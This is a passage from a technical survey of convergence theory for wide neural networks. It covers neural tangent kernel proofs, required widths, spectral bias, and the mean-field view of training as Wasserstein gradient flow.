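The bound on how far the neurons move assumes that the error decays. The proof that the error decays assumes that the kernel stays close to its initial value, and the proof of that assumes that the neurons have not moved far. The argument therefore appears circular.

We can resolve this by considering the first time a neuron could move too far. If the network is wide enough, R′ < R, because R′ shrinks as width grows and R does not. Suppose some neuron eventually reaches a distance R from its starting point, and let T be the first time this happens.

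Up to time T, every neuron is within R of its start, so the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is at least λ/2. The squared error therefore decays at least as fast as exp(−λt), and by the movement bound no neuron is further than R′ from its start at time T. But at time T one neuron is at distance R, which is larger than R′. This is a contradiction, so no neuron ever reaches distance R, and the eigenvalue bound and the error decay hold for all time.

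The argument relies on the weights moving continuously, so a neuron can't jump from inside R′ to outside R. It assumes only that no neuron has moved farther than R so far, not that the error decays forever. A smaller λ reduces R, the allowed movement, and increases R′, the bound on the actual movement. For two inputs 0.1 radian apart, λ is about 18 times smaller than at 60°, so R is about 18 times smaller and R′ about 18 times larger if the initial error is the same. The network has to be much wider to make up for this, and in general the proof requires a width that is a high power of n and 1/λ.

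Zhu formalized this argument in Lean for two-layer networks with a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh. Training updates both layers but not the biases, and the neurons start in pairs with opposite output weights. An earlier version of the proof assumed the movement bound. The final version derives it with the first-exit argument and assumes only two things about the data, that the inputs are bounded and that λ > 0. Zhu also proved that the gradient flow exists and is unique, which informal proofs usually assume. This requires care for ReLU networks because the gradient is undefined where a neuron switches on or off.

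### What Jacot and colleagues proved, and what Du and colleagues proved

Jacot and colleagues published their theorem a few months before Du and colleagues. It covers fully connected networks of any fixed depth with standard normal initial weights, a factor of 1/√width in every layer, and a smooth activation with bounded first and second derivatives. They proved that K(0) converges to a fixed kernel as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another, starting with the layer nearest the input. This kernel depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights. They then proved that for any fixed training time T, K(t) converges to the same kernel uniformly for all t between 0 and T.

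Jacot and colleagues work up through the layers to prove that the kernel stays fixed. When the layers below are already infinitely wide, the weights and activations of each neuron in the next layer change by only about 1/√width during training, and so does the kernel. The proof requires the total error, integrated over training from time 0 to T, to stay bounded as the widths grow. This holds for the square loss because the error never increases. They also prove that the limiting kernel is positive definite for distinct inputs on the unit sphere if the activation is not a polynomial and the network has at least one hidden layer. Training with this limiting kernel therefore converges to a global optimum as t goes to infinity.

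The theorem takes the width to infinity for a fixed time T and only then lets T grow. It therefore gives no finite width at which a particular network trains to zero loss, and it does not rule out that a finite network's kernel drifts away after T. Du and colleagues closed this gap for one hidden layer by proving that a single finite width works for all time. They also note that an earlier proof by Li and Liang, for the cross-entropy loss, needed a wider network to reach higher accuracy, whereas the width in their own theorem does not depend on the accuracy.

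| | Hidden layers | Activation | Width | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | any fixed number | smooth | infinite, one layer after another | up to a fixed T |
| Du and colleagues | one | ReLU | finite | unlimited |
| Zhu | one | smooth and bounded, such as tanh | finite | unlimited |

Du and colleagues extended the result to networks in which both layers train, and to gradient descent with discrete steps. Training the output weights adds a second matrix to the kernel. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the same decay rate still holds. With a constant step size η of order λ/n², each step of gradient descent multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ/2. They also ran 100 epochs of gradient descent on 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with random labels. In wider networks, training converged faster, fewer neurons switched on or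 off, and the largest distance any neuron moved was smaller, as the proof predicts.

Chizat and colleagues proved bounds on lazy training that do not require a wide model, first for a fixed training time and then for all time. For the all-time result, they assume a strongly convex loss and a tangent kernel whose smallest eigenvalue σ² is positive at initialization. If the multiplier α on the model's output is large enough, the distance to the target decays exponentially at a rate proportional to σ². If the initial output is also zero, the weights stay within O(1/α) of their starting values throughout training. Width still matters because the n × n kernel on n training examples can have a positive smallest eigenvalue only if the model has at least n parameters.

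### Where the proof uses the square loss

The bound on how far the weights move works because the integral of the error over all time is finite. Under the logistic loss, the derivative of the loss on each example replaces the error r_i, and its integral over all time is infinite, as it is for the linear model on separable data that Soudry and colleagues studied. The weights therefore eventually leave any fixed neighbourhood of their starting point, however wide the network is.

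The derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1 in absolute value, so its integral up to any fixed time T is bounded, and Jacot and colleagues' theorem still applies up to T. The difficulty arises only when training time is unlimited.

Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two ways to restore the result for cross-entropy, the version of the logistic loss for several classes. One is to add a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their initial values. The other is label smoothing, which replaces each label with target probabilities that are positive for every class. Both changes put the minimum of the loss at finite outputs. Plenk and colleagues proved that a smooth network of width m then stays close to its linearization for all time, with a gap of order 1/√m up to logarithmic factors. (With label smoothing, this holds up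 to a constant added to all the class outputs, which does not affect the predicted probabilities.)

This is consistent with the finding by Liu and colleagues that a non-linear output layer makes the kernel change, because Plenk and colleagues treat the softmax as part of the loss. The softmax turns the network's outputs into probabilities, and they linearize only the outputs that go into it.

### Why some errors disappear first

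The bound exp(−λt) describes the slowest possible case. If the kernel is fixed, we can be more precise. Take an eigenvector v of K with eigenvalue μ, and let c = v·r be the component of the error along v. Multiplying the prediction equation by v gives dc/dt = −μc, so

c(t) = c(0) exp(−μt).

Each component of the error decays independently, at a rate equal to its own eigenvalue. If v is a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the combination of outputs v₁f₁ + … + v_nf_n has a gradient of length √μ. An error along v therefore moves the weights along this gradient at a speed proportional to √μ, and each unit of movement in that direction changes the combination by √μ, so the error along v decays at rate μ.

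In the two-point example, the speed of convergence therefore depends on the labels as well as the inputs. With inputs 0.1 radian apart and initial predictions of zero, the labels (1, 1) produce an error along the eigenvector (1, 1), which decays at the rate 0.98. The labels (1, −1) produce an error along (1, −1), which decays at the rate 0.018, more than 50 times more slowly, so the network fits the average of the two labels much sooner than the difference between them.

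Jacot and colleagues measured these rates on 512 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, using a network of width 10,000 to approximate the limiting kernel. The three largest eigenvalues (under the average loss) were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenvector is almost constant across the images, so the network corrects the error in its average output about 40 times faster than any other component of the error. They then trained networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the initial function only along the second eigenvector. In theory the function should move to the target in a straight line, and wider networks came closer to doing so. The narrow networks also converged faster than the theory predicts. Jacot and colleagues suggest that this is because the narrow networks' kernel grew during training, which has the same effect as a higher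 learning rate.

The order of learning also explains why networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones, as Zhang and colleagues observed. For a wide ReLU network with a small initialization and step size η, Arora and colleagues proved that the loss after k steps is close to ½‖(I − ηK∞)^k y‖². The speed of training therefore depends on how the label vector y divides among the eigenvectors of K∞. On two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the true labels, unlike random ones, lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and gradient descent fitted them faster.

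Components with large eigenvalues often correspond to functions that vary slowly with the input. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the time needed to learn a component is proportional to 1/μ, where μ is its eigenvalue, and μ is much smaller for high frequencies.

The gap in learning speed between low and high frequencies grows polynomially with frequency for ReLU networks and exponentially for infinitely smooth activations. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* describes learning high frequencies in the kernel regime as prohibitively slow.

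Networks do not always learn low frequencies first. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) shows that in very deep networks near the linearized regime, the order of learning follows the principal modes of the data set, the patterns that account for most of its variation. In the paper's toy example, a one-dimensional input passes through random wave-like features whose frequencies centre on a nonzero value, and the network learns frequencies near that value before the low ones.

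The ordering may also extend beyond the kernel regime. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, derived an approximate formula for the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of common kernels on image data. They found that networks that learn features still learned the components of the target in the order the formula predicts.

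## How wide the network must be, and whether the kernel has to stay fixed

The first-exit argument works once R′, the bound on how far a neuron moves, is smaller than R, the distance within which the kernel keeps its positive smallest eigenvalue. If the labels are bounded, each of the n examples starts with an error of order 1, so ‖r(0)‖ is about √n. The movement bound is then R′ ≈ 2n/(λ√m), while R is of order λ/n². Up to constants, R′ < R requires √m > n³/λ², which means

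m > n⁶/λ⁴.

Du and colleagues write the condition as n⁶/(λ⁴δ³), where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails because of the random initialization. The diagonal entries of the ReLU kernel matrix are all ½, and its smallest eigenvalue, λ, is at most their average, so λ cannot exceed ½. For n = 1,000, n⁶/λ⁴ is therefore at least 1.6 × 10¹⁹, and setting δ = 0.01 multiplies that by a million.

Almost all of this width serves to keep the neurons near their starting points. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, a width of order n²/λ², about 4 million neurons here, is enough to bring the initial kernel close to its limit. Du and colleagues used only simple probability bounds to keep the proof clean, and they expected a sharper analysis to need fewer neurons.

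### Narrower lazy networks

A lazy network needs at least n weights to fit n arbitrary labels. A hidden layer of m neurons has md input weights, so a lazy proof that trains these weights and allows arbitrary labels cannot lower the required width below n/d.

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) compiles the widths that earlier proofs require. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi reduced the number of weights to about n². *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) states their condition as follows: if the square root of the number of parameters exceeds n, gradient descent converges at a geometric rate to a global optimum near its starting point. Song and colleagues lowered the number of weights to n^(5/3), or n^(3/2) if the output weights stay bounded. Montanari and Zhong reached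 the limit of n, up to logarithmic factors, for inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere. They also multiply the output by at least n/√(md), which is about 32 when md = n = 1,000 and makes the network even lazier.

Nguyen and Mondelli studied deep networks in which only the first hidden layer is very wide and the later layers taper like a pyramid. The table uses n = 1,000 and d = 100 and leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on λ. The papers scale their inputs differently, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

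| Proof | Network | Weights trained | Inputs | Width required | At n = 1,000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU | input weights | unit length, no two parallel | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | one hidden layer | input weights | normalized, separated | n²/d | 10,000 |
| Song and colleagues | one hidden layer | both layers | normalized, separated | n^(5/3)/d | 1,000 |
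| Montanari and Zhong | one hidden layer, enlarged output | input weights | uniform on a sphere, n at most a power of d | n/d | 10 |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | deep, pyramidal | all layers | normalized, separated | n² in the first hidden layer | 1,000,000 |

Other proofs for deep networks require far more neurons in every layer. The same compilation lists requirements of n⁴, n¹⁷ and n²⁴, which for 1,000 examples come to 10¹², 10⁵¹ and 10⁷² neurons. These figures reflect how loose the proofs are and are little help in predicting when training actually fails.

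*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one wide block, a feedforward block near the output whose width must exceed nd (100,000 in the example). The step size need not shrink with width, and the proof also covers training outside the lazy regime. However, it shows only that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point. A separate result states that every exact stationary point outside an exceptional set is a global minimum, but this does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum.

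For classification, much narrower networks are enough. Ji and Telgarsky used the homogeneity of ReLU networks to prove convergence under the logistic loss at a width that grows only like a power of log n. Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026) describe a similar result for deep networks in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*. That result assumes a margin, meaning a fixed gap between the two classes, and the width it needs also grows with the accuracy required. Both proofs rely on structure in the labels, whereas the proofs in the table allow any labels, including random ones.

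### How the data determine the smallest eigenvalue

The table leaves out λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which can matter more than the power of n. λ is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the 2 × 2 block for any pair of inputs. For the ReLU kernel and two unit inputs at a small angle φ, that block's smallest eigenvalue is about φ/(2π), so a single close pair makes λ small.

In high dimension, random inputs are rarely close. Among 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, even the closest of the roughly 500,000 pairs is likely to be around 65° apart. Tsipory and colleagues cite a theorem of Nguyen and Mondelli for inputs that are uniform on a sphere, with n at most a fixed power of d. It shows that a closely related eigenvalue, that of the hidden layer's features, stays above a constant independent of n and d. For ReLU networks and arbitrary inputs on a sphere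 with separation at least δ′, Karhadkar and colleagues proved that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue at initialization is at least of order δ′²/d³ if the network is wide enough.

The requirement n⁶/λ⁴ is much larger when the inputs are low-dimensional. If 1,000 inputs lie on a circle, some pair is at most 2π/1,000 radians apart, so λ is at most about 0.001 and the requirement rises from about 10¹⁹ to at least 10³⁰. In any fixed dimension, the closest pair gets closer as the number of inputs grows, and λ tends to zero.

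This weakens the argument for the population loss, which covers all possible inputs. With infinitely many inputs, the kernel matrix becomes an operator whose infinitely many eigenvalues accumulate at zero. Under a fixed kernel, each component of the error still decays at its own rate, but no single positive rate holds for all of them. The allowed distance R also shrinks to zero, so the first-exit argument gives no finite width. The all-time theorem of Chizat and colleagues has the same limitation, because it requires at least as many weights as examples.

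One way around the problem is to give up on fitting every component. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) drops the assumption that λ is positive and bounds the population loss directly. For deep ReLU networks whose width is polynomial in n, d and the number of layers, gradient descent matches the best rate known for kernel methods, with excess loss of order n^(−2β/(2β+γ)). Here β describes how well the target fits the kernel, and γ describes how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay. With β = ½ and γ = 1, the rate is n^(−1/2).

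### A finite lazy network can stop at a bad minimum

The earlier claim that a lazy model with too few weights generally stops at a minimum that is not global comes from Theorem 2.5 of Chizat and colleagues. The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex, that the model h initially outputs zero, and that the rank of its derivative Dh is constant near the initial weights. The rank condition holds at almost any starting point. If the output multiplier α is large enough, gradient flow then converges at a geometric rate to a local minimum.

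A lazy model can produce only outputs of the form Dh(w₀)(w − w₀), and the target usually lies outside this set. Weights far from w₀ may fit the target better, but gradient flow never reaches them.

A model with one weight and two outputs shows how this happens. Let h(w) = (sin w, sin 2w), multiplied by a large α, and let the target be (1, −2). Near the starting point w = 0, the scaled output is about αw·(1, 2), so it moves along a line. The closest point to the target on this line is (−0.6, −1.2), where the square loss is 1.6. Training stops there, after the weight has moved only 0.6/α. Near w = π, however, the output moves in the direction (1, −2), and w = π − 1/α gives almost exactly (1, −2), with a loss close to zero.

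Chizat and colleagues found the same behaviour in a neural network. They trained a student with 50 ReLU neurons to match a three-neuron teacher in 100 dimensions, minimizing the population loss with fresh examples at every step. The student was wide enough to represent the teacher exactly. With small initial weights it reached a low loss, but with large initial weights, which make training lazy, its loss levelled off much higher. With intermediate initial weights, the loss was still falling slowly when they ended the runs.

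This does not contradict the theorem that infinitely wide mean-field networks reach a global optimum, because Theorem 2.5 concerns a fixed, finite number of weights. The lazy network's population loss may also approach its minimum as the width grows, and it is guaranteed to do so if the limiting kernel is universal, meaning that weighted sums of the kernel can approximate any continuous function. Chizat and colleagues warn that this convergence may be unreasonably slow in high dimension.

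### What the proof actually needs

In the lazy proof, the weights have to stay near their initial values only so that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays positive. The kernel may therefore change a great deal as long as it does not become singular. Even this is more than necessary. Under gradient flow the loss obeys

L(t) = L(0) exp(−μ̄t),

where μ̄ is the average over time of the relative rate at which the loss falls. If μ̄ stays above a positive constant, the loss goes to zero exponentially, wherever the weights go. Conditions of this kind, which bound the squared gradient from below by a multiple of the loss, are called Polyak–Łojasiewicz conditions.

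Three results use this freedom in different ways. Each one pays for it with a restriction on the data, the initialization or the algorithm.

### Linearly independent inputs

The first result comes from Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2022), *On Feature Learning in Neural Networks with Global Convergence Guarantees*. They use the 1/m scaling of the mean-field analysis, with a learning rate proportional to m. They fix the output weights at +c or −c and train only the input weights, which start from standard normal values.

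The tangent kernel then has a convenient form. Let G be the n × n matrix with entries x_i·x_k/d, and let σ′_ji be the slope of the activation of neuron j on example i. The kernel is

K_ik = G_ik · c² · (the average over the neurons j of σ′_ji σ′_jk).

The matrix G depends only on the inputs, so it stays fixed while the neurons move. The smallest eigenvalue of K is at least c²λ_G times the average squared slope on the example where that average is lowest, where λ_G is the smallest eigenvalue of G. Training therefore makes progress as long as, on every example, a fixed share of the neurons have slopes that are not close to zero.

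A leaky ReLU's slope is never close to zero, so the loss falls exponentially from any starting point. For ReLU, tanh and most other activations, Chen and colleagues prove that the share of neurons whose slope is not close to zero cannot drop far unless the loss drops too. Their theorem requires a width of order (1 + c²) log(n/δ) and a c of at least a constant times λ_max/λ_G, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of G. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training loss then falls like exp(−r c²λ_G t) for some constant r.

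The features move, as is usual under 1/m scaling. Changing the output by 1 requires the neurons' inputs to change by about 1/c on average, whatever the width.

The main drawback is the condition λ_G > 0, which holds only if the input vectors are linearly independent, and therefore only if n ≤ d. Chen and colleagues call this restrictive. A linear function w·x can fit any labels on such data, so fitting them is easier than usual.

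The second drawback is the size of c. For random Gaussian inputs, the ratio λ_max/λ_G is about 9 when n = d/4 and about 360 when n = 0.81d. The required width grows with the square of this ratio, so it is about 1,600 times larger in the second case. With a larger c, each neuron also has to move less, so the network is closer to lazy training.

Chen and colleagues removed the condition n ≤ d by placing a layer of frozen random neurons before the trained one. The frozen layer maps the inputs into a space with many more dimensions, where they can be linearly independent even if n is larger than d. They trained only the second-to-last layer. In their experiments, the network learned features and could predict better than the corresponding kernel model.

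### Nearly orthogonal inputs

Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, train both layers of a ReLU network with 1/m scaling. They don't need large output weights, but they require the inputs to be nearly orthogonal. For inputs of unit length, the matrix of inner products between different inputs must have norm below about 1/√n, and less if the labels differ a lot in size. For random inputs with equal variance in every direction, this condition holds with high probability once d is at least a constant times n².

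Under this condition, a width of 4 log(n/ε) is enough for the training loss to go to zero with probability at least 1 − ε. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 47 neurons.

The logarithm comes from a union bound over the n examples. A neuron can help fit example i if it is active on x_i and its output weight has the same sign as y_i. At initialization each condition holds with probability ½, so a neuron can help fit a given example with probability ¼. The chance that none of m neurons can do so is (¾)^m, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the n examples is at most n(¾)^m. This bound falls below ε once m exceeds about 3.5 log(n/ε).

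The rest of the proof shows that no example ever loses all its useful neurons. If the prediction on an example falls to zero, the example's own gradient pushes its most active useful neuron to respond more strongly, and the combined pull of the other examples is weaker because the examples are nearly orthogonal. The neuron's output weight must also keep its sign. Gradient flow conserves a_j² − ‖w_j‖² for every neuron, so an output weight that starts at least as large in magnitude as the input weight vector can never change sign. Dana and colleagues assume this condition at initialization and give a case in which training fails without it. PyTorch's default initialization does not satisfy it.

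The result holds for any scale of the initial weights, including small scales, where neurons move far from their starting points. Convergence is exponential, with a rate of at least order 1/n. For exactly orthogonal inputs, Dana and colleagues proved that the final rate lies between orders 1/n and 1/√n. They conjecture that it is almost always of order 1/√n, and their experiments support this. A width of order log n is also necessary for such inputs, because an example that has no useful neuron at the start never gets one.

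Although the network is narrow, it has many weights. With 1,000 examples, the input dimension d is of order one million, so 47 neurons have about 47 million weights, whereas Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's lazy network needs about one million. In dimension d, the theorem covers only about √d examples. Dana and colleagues regard extending it to order d examples as an open problem that probably needs new techniques. Strongly correlated inputs are also a difficulty, because the neurons can all turn towards the same direction early in training, and the network may then be unable to fit the data.

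### Noise and weight decay

Tsipory and colleagues neither restrict the input dimension nor limit the network to one hidden layer. They change the algorithm instead, adding Gaussian noise and weight decay to gradient flow, a combination known as regularized Langevin dynamics:

dθ = −∇L dt − (1/β)Λθ dt + √(2/β) dW.

Here W is Brownian motion, the temperature 1/β sets the strength of the noise, and Λ contains the inverse variances of the initial weights. With this choice of Λ, noise and weight decay exactly balance at the initial distribution, so if the loss were constant, the weights would keep moving but their distribution would not change. With a non-constant loss, their long-run distribution is the initial one reweighted by exp(−βL).

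The proof uses a form of the second law of thermodynamics, in which the divergence between the current distribution of the weights and the long-run one never increases. This also limits how far the current distribution can drift from the initial one. An event with probability p at initialization therefore has probability at most about p^(1/(Cβ)) at any later time, for some constant C.

Tsipory and colleagues apply this to the event that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is too small. For well-separated data, this event has probability about exp(−m/n) at initialization, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. Raising this probability to the power 1/(Cβ) gives about exp(−m/(βn)), which is still small if m is much larger than βn. The kernel therefore stays well conditioned, even though the weights are not guaranteed to stay near their starting point.

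The theorem covers networks of any fixed depth with smooth activations that are bounded in the last hidden layer, such as tanh. All layers train. The expected loss falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the temperature, until it reaches a floor set by the noise. In the standard parametrization, the floor is of order n/β for one hidden layer and n²/β for deeper networks. Reaching a target loss ℓ thus requires β of order n/ℓ and a width of order n²/ℓ for one hidden layer, or β of order n²/ℓ and a width of order n³/ℓ for deeper networks. For n = 1,000 and ℓ = 0.1, that is about 10⁷ neurons for one hidden layer and 10¹⁰ per layer for a deeper network, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

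These widths are larger than the best ones for lazy training. Earlier analyses of Langevin dynamics, including the mean-field versions, also let the weights move freely, but their guaranteed convergence rates typically become exponentially slower as the noise decreases.

The noise cannot be much stronger than this theorem allows, because no theorem that covers arbitrary labels can guarantee a small training loss when β is much smaller than n. An earlier bound shows that, under similar conditions, the gap between population and training loss is at most of order √(β/n), up to a logarithmic term. If β grew more slowly than n, this gap would vanish for large n. A network that fitted random labels would then also predict random labels on new inputs, which is impossible.

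For one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues remove the floor on the loss by switching off the noise once the loss is low. Plain gradient flow then takes the loss to zero. The probability of success tends to 1 as n grows if β is of order n, the width is of order n² (up to logarithms) and d is much smaller than √n.

Whether this counts as feature learning is less clear. Tsipory and colleagues trained a tanh network with 160,000 hidden neurons on 10 images of handwritten digits, without noise and at three noise levels. With noise, the matrix of output gradients turned substantially away from its initial direction, the loss levelled off at a value proportional to 1/β, and the smallest eigenvalue of the hidden-layer features stayed away from zero. A network with three hidden layers of 10,000 neurons drifted faster.

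But the weights stayed close to those of the linearized model trained with the same noise, at a cosine distance of about 10⁻⁶. The full network reached a lower loss than its linearization only when the noise was strong enough. Random noise alone can change the gradients without giving the neurons any information about the labels, and 16,000 neurons per example is an extreme setting. Tsipory and colleagues say that their theory does not rule out lazy behaviour.

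They also tried and failed to extend the proof to the mean-field 1/m scaling. There, keeping the loss floor low requires β to be at least of order nm, while keeping the kernel well conditioned still requires m to be at least of order βn. Together these would require m to be at least of order n²m, which is impossible. Tsipory and colleagues are not surprised, because their method carries favourable properties of the initial weights forward in time, whereas mean-field training is expected to create new features that depend on the labels.

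## Training described as the motion of a distribution of neurons

Under 1/m scaling, each neuron moves a distance that does not shrink with width. The tangent kernel therefore changes during training, and a bound on its initial eigenvalues is no longer enough to prove that the loss goes to zero. The mean-field analysis instead tracks the share of neurons in each region of parameter space, which is enough to determine the output because the order of the neurons does not affect it.

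### The network as an average over neurons

In this section w_j stands for all the weights of neuron j: its output weight a_j and its d input weights, which we now call u_j. Let Ψ(w) be the function that a single neuron computes, which maps x to aσ(u·x). With 1/m scaling, the network is the average of Ψ(w₁), …, Ψ(w_m). If μ is the distribution that puts a mass of 1/m at each w_j, then

f = ∫ Ψ(w) dμ(w).

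This formula makes sense for any probability distribution μ on parameter space. A smooth density describes an infinitely wide network. All m! orderings of the neurons give the same μ, so describing the network by μ removes the permutation symmetry.

Let F(μ) denote the loss of the network with distribution μ. The integral that gives the network's output is linear in μ, so mixing two distributions in equal parts averages their outputs. Since the loss is convex in the output, F is convex in μ. In the one-neuron example of the first section, averaging the weights of two exact solutions gave a network that no longer fit the data exactly, but a network with half its neurons at each solution still does.

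Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) proved in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* that allowing infinitely many neurons instead of m lowers the best possible square loss by at most K/m, where K is the average squared output of a neuron drawn from the best distribution. This is because m neurons drawn at random from that distribution reproduce its output with an average squared error of at most K/m.

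### The first variation and the motion of one neuron

As before, r_i is the error on example i, and we take the average square loss. Suppose we replace a small share ε of the neurons with neurons from another distribution ν. The output changes by ε(f_ν − f), and to first order the loss changes by

ε ∫ J(w|μ) d(ν − μ)(w), where J(w|μ) = (1/n)[r₁Ψ(w)(x₁) + … + r_nΨ(w)(x_n)].

The function J is the first variation of the loss. It is negative at w if adding a neuron with those weights would, on average, move the predictions in the direction opposite to their current errors. Moving a small mass ε from w to w′ changes the loss by about ε[J(w′|μ) − J(w|μ)]. For other losses, the loss derivative replaces r_i, as in the kernel analysis.

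The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of neuron j is ∇J(w_j|μ)/m. The learning rate is proportional to m and cancels the 1/m, so under gradient flow

dw_j/dt = −∇J(w_j|μ).

Every neuron moves downhill on the same function J. This function changes during training because it depends on the errors, which depend on where all the neurons are. The neurons influence one another only through J.

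### The continuity equation

To get from single neurons to their distribution, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, take any smooth function φ of the weights and follow its average over the neurons. By the chain rule, this average changes at the rate −∫ ∇φ·∇J dμ. Integration by parts then gives

∂μ_t/∂t = div(μ_t ∇J(·|μ_t)).

Here μ_t(w) is the density of neurons at w at time t, and −∇J is the velocity of a neuron there. Their product, −μ_t∇J, is the flux, the mass that passes a point per unit of time. The divergence of the flux is the net outflow from a small region, and the density falls at that rate, so the minus sign in the flux becomes a plus in the equation. The density therefore changes only because neurons enter or leave. In one dimension the right-hand side is μJ″ + μ′J′. The first term raises the density where J curves upwards, because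 neurons on either side of the point move closer together, and the second moves the existing density profile towards lower J.

Width does not appear in this equation. A finite network satisfies it too, in the averaged form with φ, and differs from the infinite one only in its starting distribution. Two facts follow directly:

- The loss falls at the rate ∫ |∇J|² dμ_t, the mean squared speed of the neurons.
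- The output on x changes at the rate −(1/n)[K_t(x, x₁)r₁ + … + K_t(x, x_n)r_n], where K_t(x, x′) is the average of ∇Ψ(w)(x)·∇Ψ(w)(x′) over μ_t.

The second is the prediction equation of the kernel analysis, with a kernel that now moves with the neurons.

The equation is nonlinear and usually has no explicit solution, but it simplifies in special cases. Peyré's *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) shows that in a linear network, where σ(z) = z, a Gaussian distribution of neurons stays Gaussian, so only its covariance matrix needs tracking. According to *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026), such covariance equations have the same meaning at finite and infinite width.

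Symmetry can also simplify the equation. Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons to separate two 40-dimensional Gaussian classes that share a mean and differ only in spread. Unlike a finite set of neurons, a distribution can be unchanged by every rotation. The equation then reduces to one dimension, the length of the weight vector, and its numerical solution closely matched the histograms from training.

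### Steepest descent in the Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance W₂ measures how far mass has to travel to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan γ specifies how much mass goes from each point w to each point v, and

W₂(μ, ν)² = the smallest value of ∫ |v − w|² dγ(v, w) over all transport plans γ from μ to ν.

The squared Wasserstein distance W₂² between two sets of m neurons is the smallest mean squared distance over all ways of pairing them up. Suppose one network has neurons at 0 and 1 on a line and another has them at 1 and 2. Pairing 0 with 1 and 1 with 2 gives a mean squared distance of 1. Pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 1 gives 2. The smaller value is 1, so W₂ = √1 = 1.

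A small step of gradient descent strikes a balance between lowering the loss and staying close to the current weights. With a learning rate of τm, the new weights approximately minimize

loss + (1/2τ) × (mean squared distance that the neurons move).

If the step is small enough, the pairing with the smallest mean squared distance matches each neuron with its own new position, so the mean squared distance the neurons move equals W₂² between the old and new distributions. The step therefore approximately minimizes F(ν) + W₂(μ_t, ν)²/(2τ) over distributions ν. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto introduced this scheme for diffusion equations, and as τ shrinks to zero it leads to the continuity equation above. In this sense, gradient flow on the weights is steepest descent on F with distance measured by W₂, and it is usually called Wasserstein gradient flow.

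### The infinite-width limit over a finite time

Suppose we draw the m initial neurons independently from a distribution μ₀. As m goes to infinity, their empirical distribution converges to μ₀. By the limit theorem, the distribution of the trained neurons also converges to the solution μ_t for every fixed time t. Bach and Chizat state the theorem for smooth losses and smooth neurons whose initial weights lie in a bounded region. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU.

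Four groups published versions of this result in 2018: Mei and colleagues, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, Chizat and Bach in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*.

| | Training algorithm | Loss | Result up to a fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a fresh example at each step, with or without added noise | square | explicit error bound at finite width |
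| Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden | gradient flow, and SGD with fresh examples | square | the limit, and fluctuations of order 1/√m around it |
| Sirignano and Spiliopoulos | SGD, a fresh example at each step | square | convergence in probability, and independence of the neurons |
| Chizat and Bach | gradient flow | any smooth loss, with an optional penalty on the weights | convergence to the unique Wasserstein gradient flow |

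Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden rely on formal asymptotic arguments rather than full proofs. Chizat and Bach use the limit mainly to prove their theorem on global optima.

In the error bound of Mei and colleagues, the gap between the loss of the finite network and that of the limit is, with high probability, at most a constant times

e^(CT) · √(max(1/m, ε)) · √(D + log(m/ε)),

where T is the training time, ε the step size and D the number of weights per neuron. With D = 1,000, m = 1,000,000 and ε = 1/1,000,000, the last two factors multiply to about 0.03. The width has to be large compared with D, and the number of examples does not enter. The factor e^(CT) makes the bound useful only for short training times, a limitation that the later section on convergence speed takes up.

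Sirignano and Spiliopoulos also proved propagation of chaos, which means that any fixed number of neurons, say the first ten, become independent draws from μ_t as m grows, even though all the neurons train together. Each neuron contributes only 1/m of the output, so its effect on any other neuron vanishes. They trained networks of four widths on MNIST handwritten digits and plotted the distribution of the output weights. The plots for 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons were nearly identical.

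The original proofs restricted the initial weights in different ways. Chizat and Bach required them to lie in a bounded region, which rules out Gaussian weights. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, removed that restriction for networks without a penalty on the weights whose activation has a bounded and Lipschitz derivative. They proved that the flow exists and is unique from any initial distribution with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. They also proved that if initial distributions converge in W₂, the flows starting from them converge uniformly up to any fixed time.

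### Why convexity in μ is not enough

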